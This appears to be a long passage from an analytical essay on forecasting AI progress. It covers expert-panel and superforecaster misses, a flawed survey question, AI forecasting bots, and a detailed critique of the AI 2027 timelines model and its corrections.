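The fourth round, in late 2025, had produced a similar miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, so the expected 14% was about two. The forecast was too low, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence that AI is four years ahead of what the experts expected.

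These misses matter more because they are in the same direction as the tournament's errors three years earlier. A larger panel does not correct an error that its members share. Someone using the panel's forecasts could reasonably expect its near-term medians on AI benchmarks to be too low and adjust them upward. But the misses give little guidance on how far to adjust the date for artificial general intelligence.

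### When a share of votes became a probability

A panel's answers can also mislead readers who misunderstand the question. The institute's report on the first three rounds stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario of AI progress. But the institute had actually asked the experts what percentage of the panel's own members would choose "rapid", over "moderate" or "slow", when looking back at the end of 2030.

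titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that the institute had run together. A person can estimate the chance that progress will be rapid, the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, or the share of the panel that will choose it. The institute asked for the share, described the question in a footnote as if it concerned the panel's choice, and reported the answers as if they were the chance of rapid progress.

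The numbers can differ widely, as a variation on titotal's example shows. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks 90% of the panel will recognise it if it happens and 20% will choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. The expected share choosing "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. The institute penalises the square of the error, so 36% is the best answer. If it penalised the absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, because that is the more likely of the two results.

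Inferring what the experts believed from their answers is even less reliable. If experts who made those assumptions about the panel answered 23%, they would believe that rapid progress had only a 4% chance. If they expected 10% of the panel to be wrong whether or not progress was rapid, the same answer would imply 16%. If they misread the question and gave their own probability, it would be 23%. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading it. The question came with three and a half pages of text, mostly describing the scenarios, so others probably misread it too.

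By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert thought 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario. The corrected statement was accurate, but it still didn't show what the experts believed about AI. Yarrow Bouchard, the critic who first noticed the problem, also objected that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious, because it included household robots that can load a dishwasher. A panelist who expected less progress than that still had to choose one of the three scenarios.

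Asking about votes lets the institute score the forecasts, because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid but can still count how the panel voted. Ezra Karger, a researcher there, added that a question about the panel gets useful information even from someone who would call any outcome "rapid". titotal replied that a single number cannot separate an expert's view of AI from their view of the panel, and suggested asking about both. The dispute concerned one question out of 18, and titotal did not think it undermined the rest of the report.

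The 2026 question about artificial general intelligence avoids part of the problem because forecasters answer it with a probability. But that probability is for more than half of the panel agreeing that such a system exists. If two forecasters expect the same technology in the same year, the one who thinks experts will keep denying it long after it arrives should give a later date than the one who thinks they will recognize it.

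### A year of forecasts by people who expected AI soon

The panel's members mostly expect slower progress than people in the AI safety community do. The website AI Digest used its newsletter and posts on X to recruit 421 forecasters, largely from that community, to predict what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Half of the forecasters expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

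| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
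| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good for a year of such fast change. Some starting values were out of date almost immediately, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Even starting from these higher scores, a forecast of no further change would have been less accurate than the median forecast on both tests. The difference was small on SWE-bench Verified, where the no-change forecast would have been off by nine percentage points and the median forecast was off by seven.

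Forecasts missed by more on Cybench than on any other benchmark. Some forecasters who explained their answers had called the test hard without checking how quickly scores were already rising. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because skill at breaking into computers would attract scrutiny. A forecaster could be wrong about what companies would publish and still be right about the technology.

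The survey's starting figure for revenue was partly from August 2024, which lowered the answers, as Cotra suspected it had lowered her own forecast. Epoch estimates that the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which would give at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting point. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold. So even people who expected transformative AI within a few years underestimated how much customers would soon pay for existing systems.

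Forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probability was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time, though three questions are too few to establish much. The weapons forecast was the furthest off. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give useful help to someone with only basic training, but according to Epoch, GPT-5.2 seems able to do so.

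### Why the scores did not settle the argument about timelines

Forecasters who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. The early group had tended to predict higher benchmark scores. Higher forecasts would have been more accurate on Cybench but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified, so the difference does not clearly count against the early group.

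People who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is over how closely benchmark scores track progress towards machines that can do whole jobs.

Suppose two forecasters both give a 50% chance that a model will score above 40% on FrontierMath by the end of the year. One thinks such a model would be about four years from automating research, and the other thinks thirty. If a model then scores 40.7%, the result gives an observer no reason to prefer either timeline, because both forecasters considered it equally likely. A hundred more questions on which they gave the same probabilities wouldn't help the observer choose, however well both forecasters did.

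One year's outcomes can support one camp over the other only where the two made different predictions. People who think benchmarks mean little should expect large gaps between scores and useful work, and be willing to say how large, while people who think benchmarks mean a lot should expect companies to hand over more of their research to AI as scores rise. Epoch recommends collecting more data on such real-world effects, partly because forecasters had less to go on when predicting them. The revenue result is an early piece of that data, and it suggests AI was becoming useful faster than either camp had predicted. But companies can pay a great deal for a tool that helps their staff even if it comes nowhere near replacing them.

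The survey also had few participants with very long timelines. Since 90% of participants expected human-level machines by 2040, most of the later half expected them in the 2030s. Comparing the two halves' scores therefore gives almost no information about someone who expects such machines in 2070.

### Forecasts made by AI

AI systems now make forecasts too, and could be another source of predictions about AI progress. They can answer thousands of questions, so researchers can measure their accuracy much faster than a person's.

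Since 2024, Metaculus has compared AI systems, or bots, with its best human forecasters. It gives the same questions to the bots and a team of ten professionals, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. In spring 2026 the questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public. The bot team consists of the ten bots that do best on separate questions, so a bot cannot get onto the team through luck on the questions used for the comparison. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities.

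*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the professionals for each season. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
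| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference has a p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 94% of the time, though this does not prove that they were equal. For spring, Metaculus gives a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions, so either side could have had a modest advantage. The mid-2025 interval was much lower, entirely below −11.

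Individual professionals still have an advantage. Four of the ten beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring. Pooling helped the bots only up to a point, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Taking a median helped in the 2022 tournament because most participants were reasonably skilled, but a median of mostly weak forecasters can be worse than the forecast of a good one.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate comparison called ForecastBench. In 2025 the best language model on it had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extrapolated this trend to predict that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely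 reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

The panel had expected slower progress than the straight-line extrapolation. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. These forecasts look too late, though they could still prove right, because matching the human score is easier than beating it. The panel's forecast for time horizons also looks too late.

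Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, disputes that AI has caught up with them. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human score comes from one exercise in 2024, in which superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. The institute has to estimate how those forecasters would have done on today's questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also cited Metaculus, where it said professionals had won every season by a wide margin. That claim was out of date, since neither result from 2026 showed a clear winner.

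Its better objection is that some systems may be copying market prices. When the institute gave GPT-4.5 the prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Copying can make a system very accurate on questions with a busy market, but it would help much less in forecasting when AI will automate research, because that question has no well-tested price to copy.

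### Models predicting science and their own benchmarks

The evidence least favorable to AI forecasters comes from predicting scientific progress. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test called CUSP from 4,760 scientific advances reported between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked six models whether an advance would happen, what method would achieve it and when it would appear. They focused on events after each model's training data ended.

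The models were good at picking the method from four options. GPT-5.4 got 79% right, compared with 25% for guessing. But it was 49% accurate at predicting whether an advance would happen, and no model did better than 53%. Always answering "no" would have scored 57%. These questions mixed real findings with slightly altered versions that had not come true, so answering them correctly required judging fine details, not just knowing that a field was advancing quickly.

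All six models also predicted dates that were too late, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and about three years for the much older GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues regard this as a systematic bias towards caution, but their test would make even an ideal forecaster look late because it includes only advances that had already arrived. Suppose each of many possible advances is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 36 months. The sensible guess for each is about month 18. If researchers write the test after seven months, the advances they can include will have arrived, on average, between months three and four, so the sensible forecaster will appear to be more than 14 months too late.

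The comparison with a simple baseline has a similar flaw. The baseline always guessed the average date of the events, which nobody could have known beforehand, and it scored far better than any model. The events after GPT-5.4's training data ended spanned only about seven months, so a guess near the middle could not be far off.

Wu and colleagues also wrote questions about events that had not yet happened, which avoids this problem. One concerned OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI can use a computer. The best score in April 2026 was 79.6%, and the researchers asked when it would reach 83%. Every model predicted a date after May, when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%. The models made the same error as the human panel, though this is only one question, and the researchers chose it as an example after the answer was known.

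Wu and colleagues gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence on 100 advances in AI and asked whether each would happen. The participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. But the researchers recruited the participants after many of the events had occurred and could only ask them to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o was also years behind the systems that matched Metaculus's professionals, so the experiment does not show how people compare with the best AI forecasters now.

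Even a very accurate AI forecaster would not be a fully independent check on human forecasters. Language models are trained on text that includes published timelines, trend lines and arguments about them, and they can find more through search. If a bot gives the same date for automated research as the expert panel, it may have reached that date independently or drawn on the panel's report. Researchers can at least investigate this by running the bot again without the report and seeing whether the date changes.

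## The AI 2027 timelines forecast and the attack on its curves

The expert panels explained their answers in writing, but outsiders could not rerun their reasoning with different numbers. In April 2025 the AI 2027 team published a forecast with its code, so anyone could rerun it. AI 2027 is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, and almost a million people visited its website within weeks. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) argues that this date was plausible.

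Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and three professional forecasters at FutureSearch separately forecast when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder" for its own use. With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many copies of this system as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The system would not need to decide which experiments were worth running. All the forecasters assumed no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or major supply disruption.

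### Extending the time horizon

One of the forecast's two methods extended METR's time-horizon trend. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls a straight line "a great place for a forecast to start". The forecasters used horizons at 80% success, which was 15 minutes for the best public model of early 2025. They chose a current doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's seven months for 2019 to 2025 and faster rates in more recent data.

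They also had to decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of working time. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but METR's tasks are easier than real ones, so he raised the requirement to ten working years on METR's scale. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

Finally, they had to choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes d months, the first n doublings take

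d(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10d(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

With d at 4.5 months and a start in March 2025, the two curves reach the two targets on these dates:

| | Jurkovic's target (10 doublings) | Lifland's target (16.3 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | December 2028 (45 months) | April 2031 (73 months) |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | August 2027 (29 months) | April 2028 (37 months) |

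The full model also added about four months for AI to become cheap and fast enough, subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they have released to the public, and then shortened the remaining time because AI would speed up AI research. Largely because of this last adjustment, Lifland's median was August 2027, earlier than either date in his column. The forecasters gave most inputs a range, and the program drew from those ranges thousands of times to produce a distribution of dates.

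### Adding up the gaps

Lifland trusted the other method more. It starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. The forecasters first estimated when AI would score 1.5 on five of these tasks, about what the best human could score in eight hours. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months it would take to close each gap at 2024's pace of progress.

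| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

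Lifland's estimate of six months for work without tests is an example of how such numbers were produced. He guessed that taking away automatic feedback on the benchmark would add one to 18 months. He multiplied this by two to ten, because many real tasks are much harder to check than the benchmark's, and then by 10% to 50%, because an AI able to finish huge coding projects would already have learned to cope with poor feedback. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges, got 0.8 to 45 months, which has a median of six, and wrote that "this seems roughly right so I'll go with that".

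Three sets of forecasters followed the same steps, and their totals differ by more than a factor of two. The method did little to reduce their disagreement, but it does show where they disagreed. FutureSearch expected progress to longer tasks to take less time than the other two did, and almost everything else to take far more.

A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* argued that this way of forecasting has a bad record, because people discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously remote from the real goal, although people did once think a machine would need general intelligence to play chess. Lifland allowed 5.5 months, or 13% of his total, for gaps he had not thought of, which is small if past surprises are a guide.

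### From the models to the final dates

Each forecaster then adjusted for what the models left out.

| Median date | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time horizon | 2027 | 2027 | Not given |
| Adding up the gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| All-things-considered forecast | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

*Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* attributes FutureSearch's extra year mainly to the chance of government intervention or war, trouble at the leading companies, and companies focusing on something other than coding. It adds that working inside a model makes it "hard to consider every factor". Lifland later explained his own adjustment in a similar way, saying that factors outside the model seemed more likely to delay a superhuman coder than to speed it up. He published code for the simulation but no calculation for these two years.

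None of the final medians was 2027. *Comments on "AI 2027"* objected that a project with this name was likely to look wrong just before its warning was needed. AI 2027's writers answered that 2027 had been their most likely year. In a forecast with a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes well before the median. For example, after Lifland revised the time horizon method in May 2025, its most likely year was 2027 and its median was February 2029. The distinction is sound, but a title cannot convey it, and the project added a note to its website in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings.

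### A horizon that becomes infinite

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who later wrote about the mistake in the expert panel's report, published a long critique of the model, mainly of its superexponential curve. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only 10d months. If d is 4.5, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around December 2028.

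It does so from any starting point. Ten doublings take 29 months and fifteen take 36, so starting with a horizon 32 times shorter, which adds five doublings, delays arrival by only about six months. Under exponential growth the delay would be 22.5 months. A Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, and the median moved only to 2035.

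The forecasters replied that it makes no sense to change the starting horizon alone. If doublings get faster as the horizon grows, an AI with a much shorter horizon must be on an earlier, slower part of the curve. Moving the starting point back five doublings raises the current doubling time from 4.5 months to 7.6, and AI would need 31 months to complete those five doublings. With this adjustment, the superexponential curve is more sensitive to the starting point than the exponential one.

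That deals with the nanoseconds, but raising the target still barely delays the forecast. Lifland raised his because METR's tasks are easier than real work. His target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, yet it takes less than eight months longer to reach on this superexponential curve, compared with 28 months longer on the exponential.

The result depends much more on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. At 5%, Lifland's target would be 51 months away instead of 37, and at 15% it would be 28 months away. The forecasters had no measurement to support the 10% figure, and the April model used it as a fixed value. Lifland gave it a range in May.

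### Are long tasks easier to extend?

Part of the case for the curve was that horizons had doubled about every 3.5 months since the start of 2024. titotal pointed out that a one-off switch to a faster exponential would look the same. METR's January 2026 revision confirmed the speed-up. *METR Time Horizons* describes a change from about 3.3-fold growth a year to tenfold, which is faster than the 6.3-fold implied by a doubling time of 4.5 months. So the forecasters were right to depart from the seven-month trend, but the speed-up does not show that doubling times keep getting shorter.

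They also argued that for people, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes less extra skill than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. On their curve, the doubling from one month takes about 63% as much time as the doubling from one day. titotal doubted this, particularly for language models, which are trained on many tutorials for short jobs and very few worked examples of year-long ones.

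The April forecast raised a third argument without fully endorsing it, and the authors later made it the main argument in their defence. An AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because no task that people can do would be too long for it. An exponentially growing horizon would still be finite on every date. So if companies can build such an AI, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some stage.

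The argument is better than it first sounds, because the horizon measures AI against people, so an infinite horizon would not require the AI to solve infinitely hard problems. But the argument leaves open when the acceleration begins and what shape it takes. Growth could be almost exactly exponential until AI is close to human level on everything, and the forecast concerns the years before that.

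titotal pressed the point with the end of the curve. At the median settings, the horizon goes from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, before counting any help from AI in the research. What could happen in five weeks to cause that? The authors' answer is that very long tasks use the same few skills again and again, such as making plans and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can manage 1,000 years of work needs little more to manage 10,000. titotal's answer is that a person on a long project keeps learning, perhaps even taking another degree along the way, and that for an AI this would mean new data and new training. The dispute turns on whether long projects mostly reuse old skills or keep demanding new ones, and no AI has yet worked on projects long enough to show which.

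The nearest evidence, from Nguyen and Fithian, covers shorter tasks. They found that longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI in the range that includes the model's starting horizon of 15 minutes. Above 30 minutes, each doubling in length added about the same difficulty. The data therefore suggest that each of the next few doublings will be at least as hard as the last, whereas the curve assumes each will be easier. Lifland expects doublings to become substantially easier only for tasks lasting weeks or months, which the data do not cover.

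He later tried to check his intuition by estimating how hard doublings would be at various horizon lengths, without looking at what his estimates implied for the curve. The estimates implied that the formula was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. He tried other formulas but found none that was as simple and fitted better, so he kept this one.

### Other curves through the same points

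Even someone who accepts superexponential growth has many curves to choose from. titotal fitted two such curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. One used the forecasters' own formula, and the other accelerated more gently. Both fit the points closely, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite time horizon and the second gave one of only a few months.

titotal then drew six futures, each with a plausible story, and endorsed none of them. On METR's long-run trend, AI reached Lifland's target in 2035. If the faster growth since 2024 was the new normal, it got there in mid-2029. If progress levelled off after a last burst, it never did. The authors liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have been at home on their own blog. They differed over what to do next. titotal thought that 11 points could not support a model with so many parts, while the authors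 thought that leaving a part out amounts to guessing that it has no effect.

New data have only slightly narrowed the choice between the two curves. Without the model's other adjustments, the constant doubling time in the first table gives an 80% horizon of 2.2 hours for May 2026, and the shrinking doubling time gives 2.9 hours. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Mythos preview that month was 3.1 hours. For November, the curves give 5.4 and 12 hours, and the best models had a horizon of perhaps seven hours. METR also changed its tasks twice over the period, which could easily hide a difference of this size.

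### The published graph

The curve most people saw, on the AI 2027 website, did not come from the model. It rose through METR's data, and according to its caption each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. Lifland explained that he had chosen 15% so that the curve would reach a superhuman coder at roughly the date in the story. He had meant to replace the curve with a path from the simulation but ran out of time before publication.

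Months after the critique, the forecasters found that the line did not match its caption either. Their code made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself.

Two of the scenario's writers, Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, had meanwhile pointed out that OpenAI's newest models fell close to the line, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to tell. In August a commenter on tdo's post called GPT-5 strong evidence against the superexponential model, because its 80% horizon was 25 minutes and the line showed four hours for the end of 2025. But supporters and critics were both using a line drawn to fit the story. On the superexponential curve in the first table, the horizon would have been about 33 minutes in August and 65 in December, so GPT-5 was only slightly behind that curve.

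The forecasters apologised for the graph but thought titotal overstated its importance. A typical path from the model would have been lower in 2025, so the OpenAI results would have been above it and looked like better evidence for short timelines. This is a fair point about the direction of the error, but it does not help a reader who judged the model by how well the line fitted the past.

titotal made a similar complaint about RE-Bench. The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, assumed a ceiling of about 2, and found that AI would reach 1.5 during 2026. The simulation never used this result. Each forecaster had entered a personal range of dates, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling as well, the fit put it barely above the scores AI had already reached, which nobody believed. The early part of an S-curve says almost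 nothing about where it will level off, so the forecasters had to guess the ceiling. They had published their personal ranges, but readers could easily have thought that the fitted curve drove the forecast. The authors clarified the text and later agreed that the RE-Bench step had little point.

### What the corrections changed

The most consequential mistake was in the formula for how much AI speeds up research. The model began with a speed of 1.1, meaning that AI was making progress in algorithms 10% faster, and in Lifland's version ended at 8.5 with the superhuman coder. He had intended the gain above 1 to grow by a constant percentage, which gives a speed of 1.87 at the halfway point:

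1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The code applied the constant percentage to the whole speed:

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

titotal exposed the problem by running the formula backwards. For 2022 it gave a speed of about 0.6, as if AI had been holding researchers back. Lifland and Jurkovic's page now says that the error moved the median by about nine months.

Lifland had already revised the model in May, after comments from another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest change allowed for diminishing returns to research effort and delayed the time horizon method's median by 13 months. Together, the revisions moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029, and correcting the speed-up formula moved it to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters paid both critics $500. They also withdrew their argument that companies releasing models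 sooner after training supported the superexponential curve, because earlier releases would, if anything, make recent progress look faster than it was.

They conceded very little about the curve itself. They came to think that their 45% weight on superexponential growth had been too low, and they kept the formula in the replacement model they released on 31 December 2025.

The median moved 27 months with hardly any new data about AI, so it was not a firm result. It ended up close to 2030, Lifland's all-things-considered forecast from April. His judgement may have allowed for faults in the model that he couldn't yet name, or errors that produce a surprising date may get more scrutiny than errors that produce a comfortable one. The corrections do not favour either explanation, although critics found most of the errors and had no reason to push the date towards 2030.

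### Guesses with and without mathematics

Many readers cared less about the formula than about how the project had presented it. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, the researcher Saffron Huang says that the AI 2027 writers' emphasis on their forecasting and research credentials creates an "intended illusion", especially for people who have thought little about AI. titotal objected to treating a rough model as rigorous research and to people basing life decisions on it, but not to rough models or science fiction in themselves.

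The forecasters answered that people cannot avoid such decisions. Someone choosing whether to start law school is betting on how long lawyers will be in demand, even if they refuse to put a number on it. The evidence is too thin to settle the date, so the choice is between intuition alone and intuition combined with a model. Publishing a model also lets other people find its mistakes, as titotal did.

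The model seems to have adjusted views that its authors already held. One of the scenario's writers said that they had formed their timelines and nearly finished the story before METR published its graph, so that trend cannot have been the original source of the date. But Lifland said that the modelling had moved his own timelines, first earlier and then later, and that it was a significant reason for Kokotajlo's move to 2028. He also said that he had tried not to tune the inputs to match his beliefs but had probably done so to some extent. The model therefore supports those views much less than an independent estimate would.

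In June 2025 Lifland was reluctant to add a prominent warning about the guesswork in the forecast, because he feared that readers would then dismiss it altogether. He acknowledged that this might be motivated reasoning. That December the authors added a disclaimer saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and involves high levels of uncertainty". The tables of inputs had already made this clear, but most of the scenario's readers had not read them.

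The blogger dynomight, in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, questioned whether the forecast needed its mathematics. A simulation is most useful when something follows well-understood rules with complicated consequences. Climate is an example, because no one can work out in their head how oceans, clouds and ice interact. A simulation would help less with forecasting how many countries will have nuclear weapons in 2105. Nine countries acquired them in about 80 years, so a forecaster might start from 18 and adjust. The time horizon method mostly forecasts how fast one line will rise, and the rules behind that rise are not well understood. dynomight also thought the equations made the forecast look weaker than it was, since a flaw in them would not stop AI's time horizons from growing.

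Dynomight drew 50 curves by hand on METR's graph, each showing a future that seemed plausible, and counted how many curves had reached each 80% time horizon by each date.

| 80% horizon | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Curves reaching it by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2028.7 | 2032.3 | 2039.3 | 94% |
| One year | 2029.5 | 2034.8 | 2041.4 | 88% |
| Ten years | 2029.2 | 2037.7 | 2045.0 | 54% |

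The percentiles evidently leave out the curves that never reach the horizon. Otherwise the 10th-percentile date for the ten-year horizon could not be earlier than the one for the one-year horizon. Only 54% of the curves reach the ten-year horizon by 2050, so counting all 50 curves moves its median from 2037 to after 2045.

Drawing curves by hand has its own biases. One reader found that after drawing one curve for very fast progress, it felt silly to draw ten more like it, even if you thought fast progress was likely. The drawing tool showed only one curve at a time to discourage this. Another reader saw no point in turning probabilities into scribbles and back. dynomight replied that it was easier to imagine one possible future than to state the chance of reaching a given horizon by a given date.

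The scribbled curves now look too slow. If the time horizon is seven hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches one month in about April 2028, earlier than the 10th percentile. The blogger has since agreed that the curves gave acceleration too low a probability. The drawing shows this, but not why each curve bends where it does. By contrast, when the AI 2027 model was wrong about the speed-up from AI, a critic could trace the error to one line of code, and the authors could say how many months it had shifted the forecast.

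## Forecasts built from components

Splitting a forecast into parts makes its errors easier to trace. Many forecasters hope it will also make the forecast more accurate, since the future price of computing, for example, seems easier to estimate than the date when AI can do everyone's job. But someone still has to estimate each part and decide how the parts fit together.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

The simplest way to combine probability estimates is to multiply them. In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, did this in an entry to an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. They estimated the chance that "transformative AGI", meaning AI able to do nearly all human work, including physical work, for under $25 an hour, would arrive by 2043. They listed ten things that would have to happen and estimated the probability of each,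 assuming the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying the ten probabilities gave 0.4%.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
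| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

Ten steps at 58% each would give the same 0.4%. Ten at 75% give 5.6%, and ten at 90% give 35%. Few people could say with confidence whether a step like these should get 75% or 90%, but using 90% for all ten makes the final probability about six times higher.

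Errors distort the product much less when they go in different directions. Ten steps of 58% multiply to 0.43%. If half of them should have been 68% and the other half 48%, the correct product is 0.37%, which is close. If all ten should have been 68%, it is 2.1%, about five times as high. Multiplying therefore works tolerably well when a forecaster's errors are independent, but badly when every estimate is slightly too pessimistic.

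Critics objected that the list made success look harder than it is, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a very capable AI could manage with clumsy robots. One commenter compared the method to a mistake about bell curves. Suppose five independent quantities each follow a bell curve centered on zero, and success requires their sum to be above zero. The chance of success is 50%, but someone who requires each quantity to be above zero will calculate 1/2⁵, or about 3%.

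Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had expected this objection. They had tried to choose steps that any route to transformative AGI would have to include, and their probabilities were conditional. For example, they assumed that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world does. The 70% for war was their probability that no war would delay AGI past 2043, so it allowed for wars that didn't have that effect. They also thought it better to judge such obstacles one at a time than to risk "invisibly smushing them together".

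Multiplying the probabilities is correct if all ten steps are necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. In practice, it is hard to keep track of what each number already includes. By the authors' figures, the first five steps have only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, so if they do happen, it will probably be shortly before the deadline. One reader argued that this leaves little time for a war or pandemic to interfere, yet the last five steps imply a 62% chance that something will. The authors drew the opposite conclusion, that a late arrival leaves no time to make up for a delay. Which conclusion is right depends on whether the 1% describes a world without disasters or the real one, and readers who had studied the essay closely disagreed about that.

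Three years later, some of the steps look much likelier than the authors thought. The best models can complete software tasks that take a person about a week, which makes 60% for the algorithms seem low. The 16% for running costs rested on assuming that matching a brain takes about a million computer operations per synapse. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) quoted the philosopher Toby Ord as finding that "the hourly costs for some models are now close to human costs". Ord was warning about rising costs, but his finding also means that some AI already costs roughly the same as a person's wage, at least on the tasks it can do. The learning step is less clear, since at the end of 2025 Kokotajlo still regarded learning on the job and learning from few examples as AI's two most plausible limitations. Progress in software is little evidence about robots, and nobody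 can score the five derailments until much nearer 2043.

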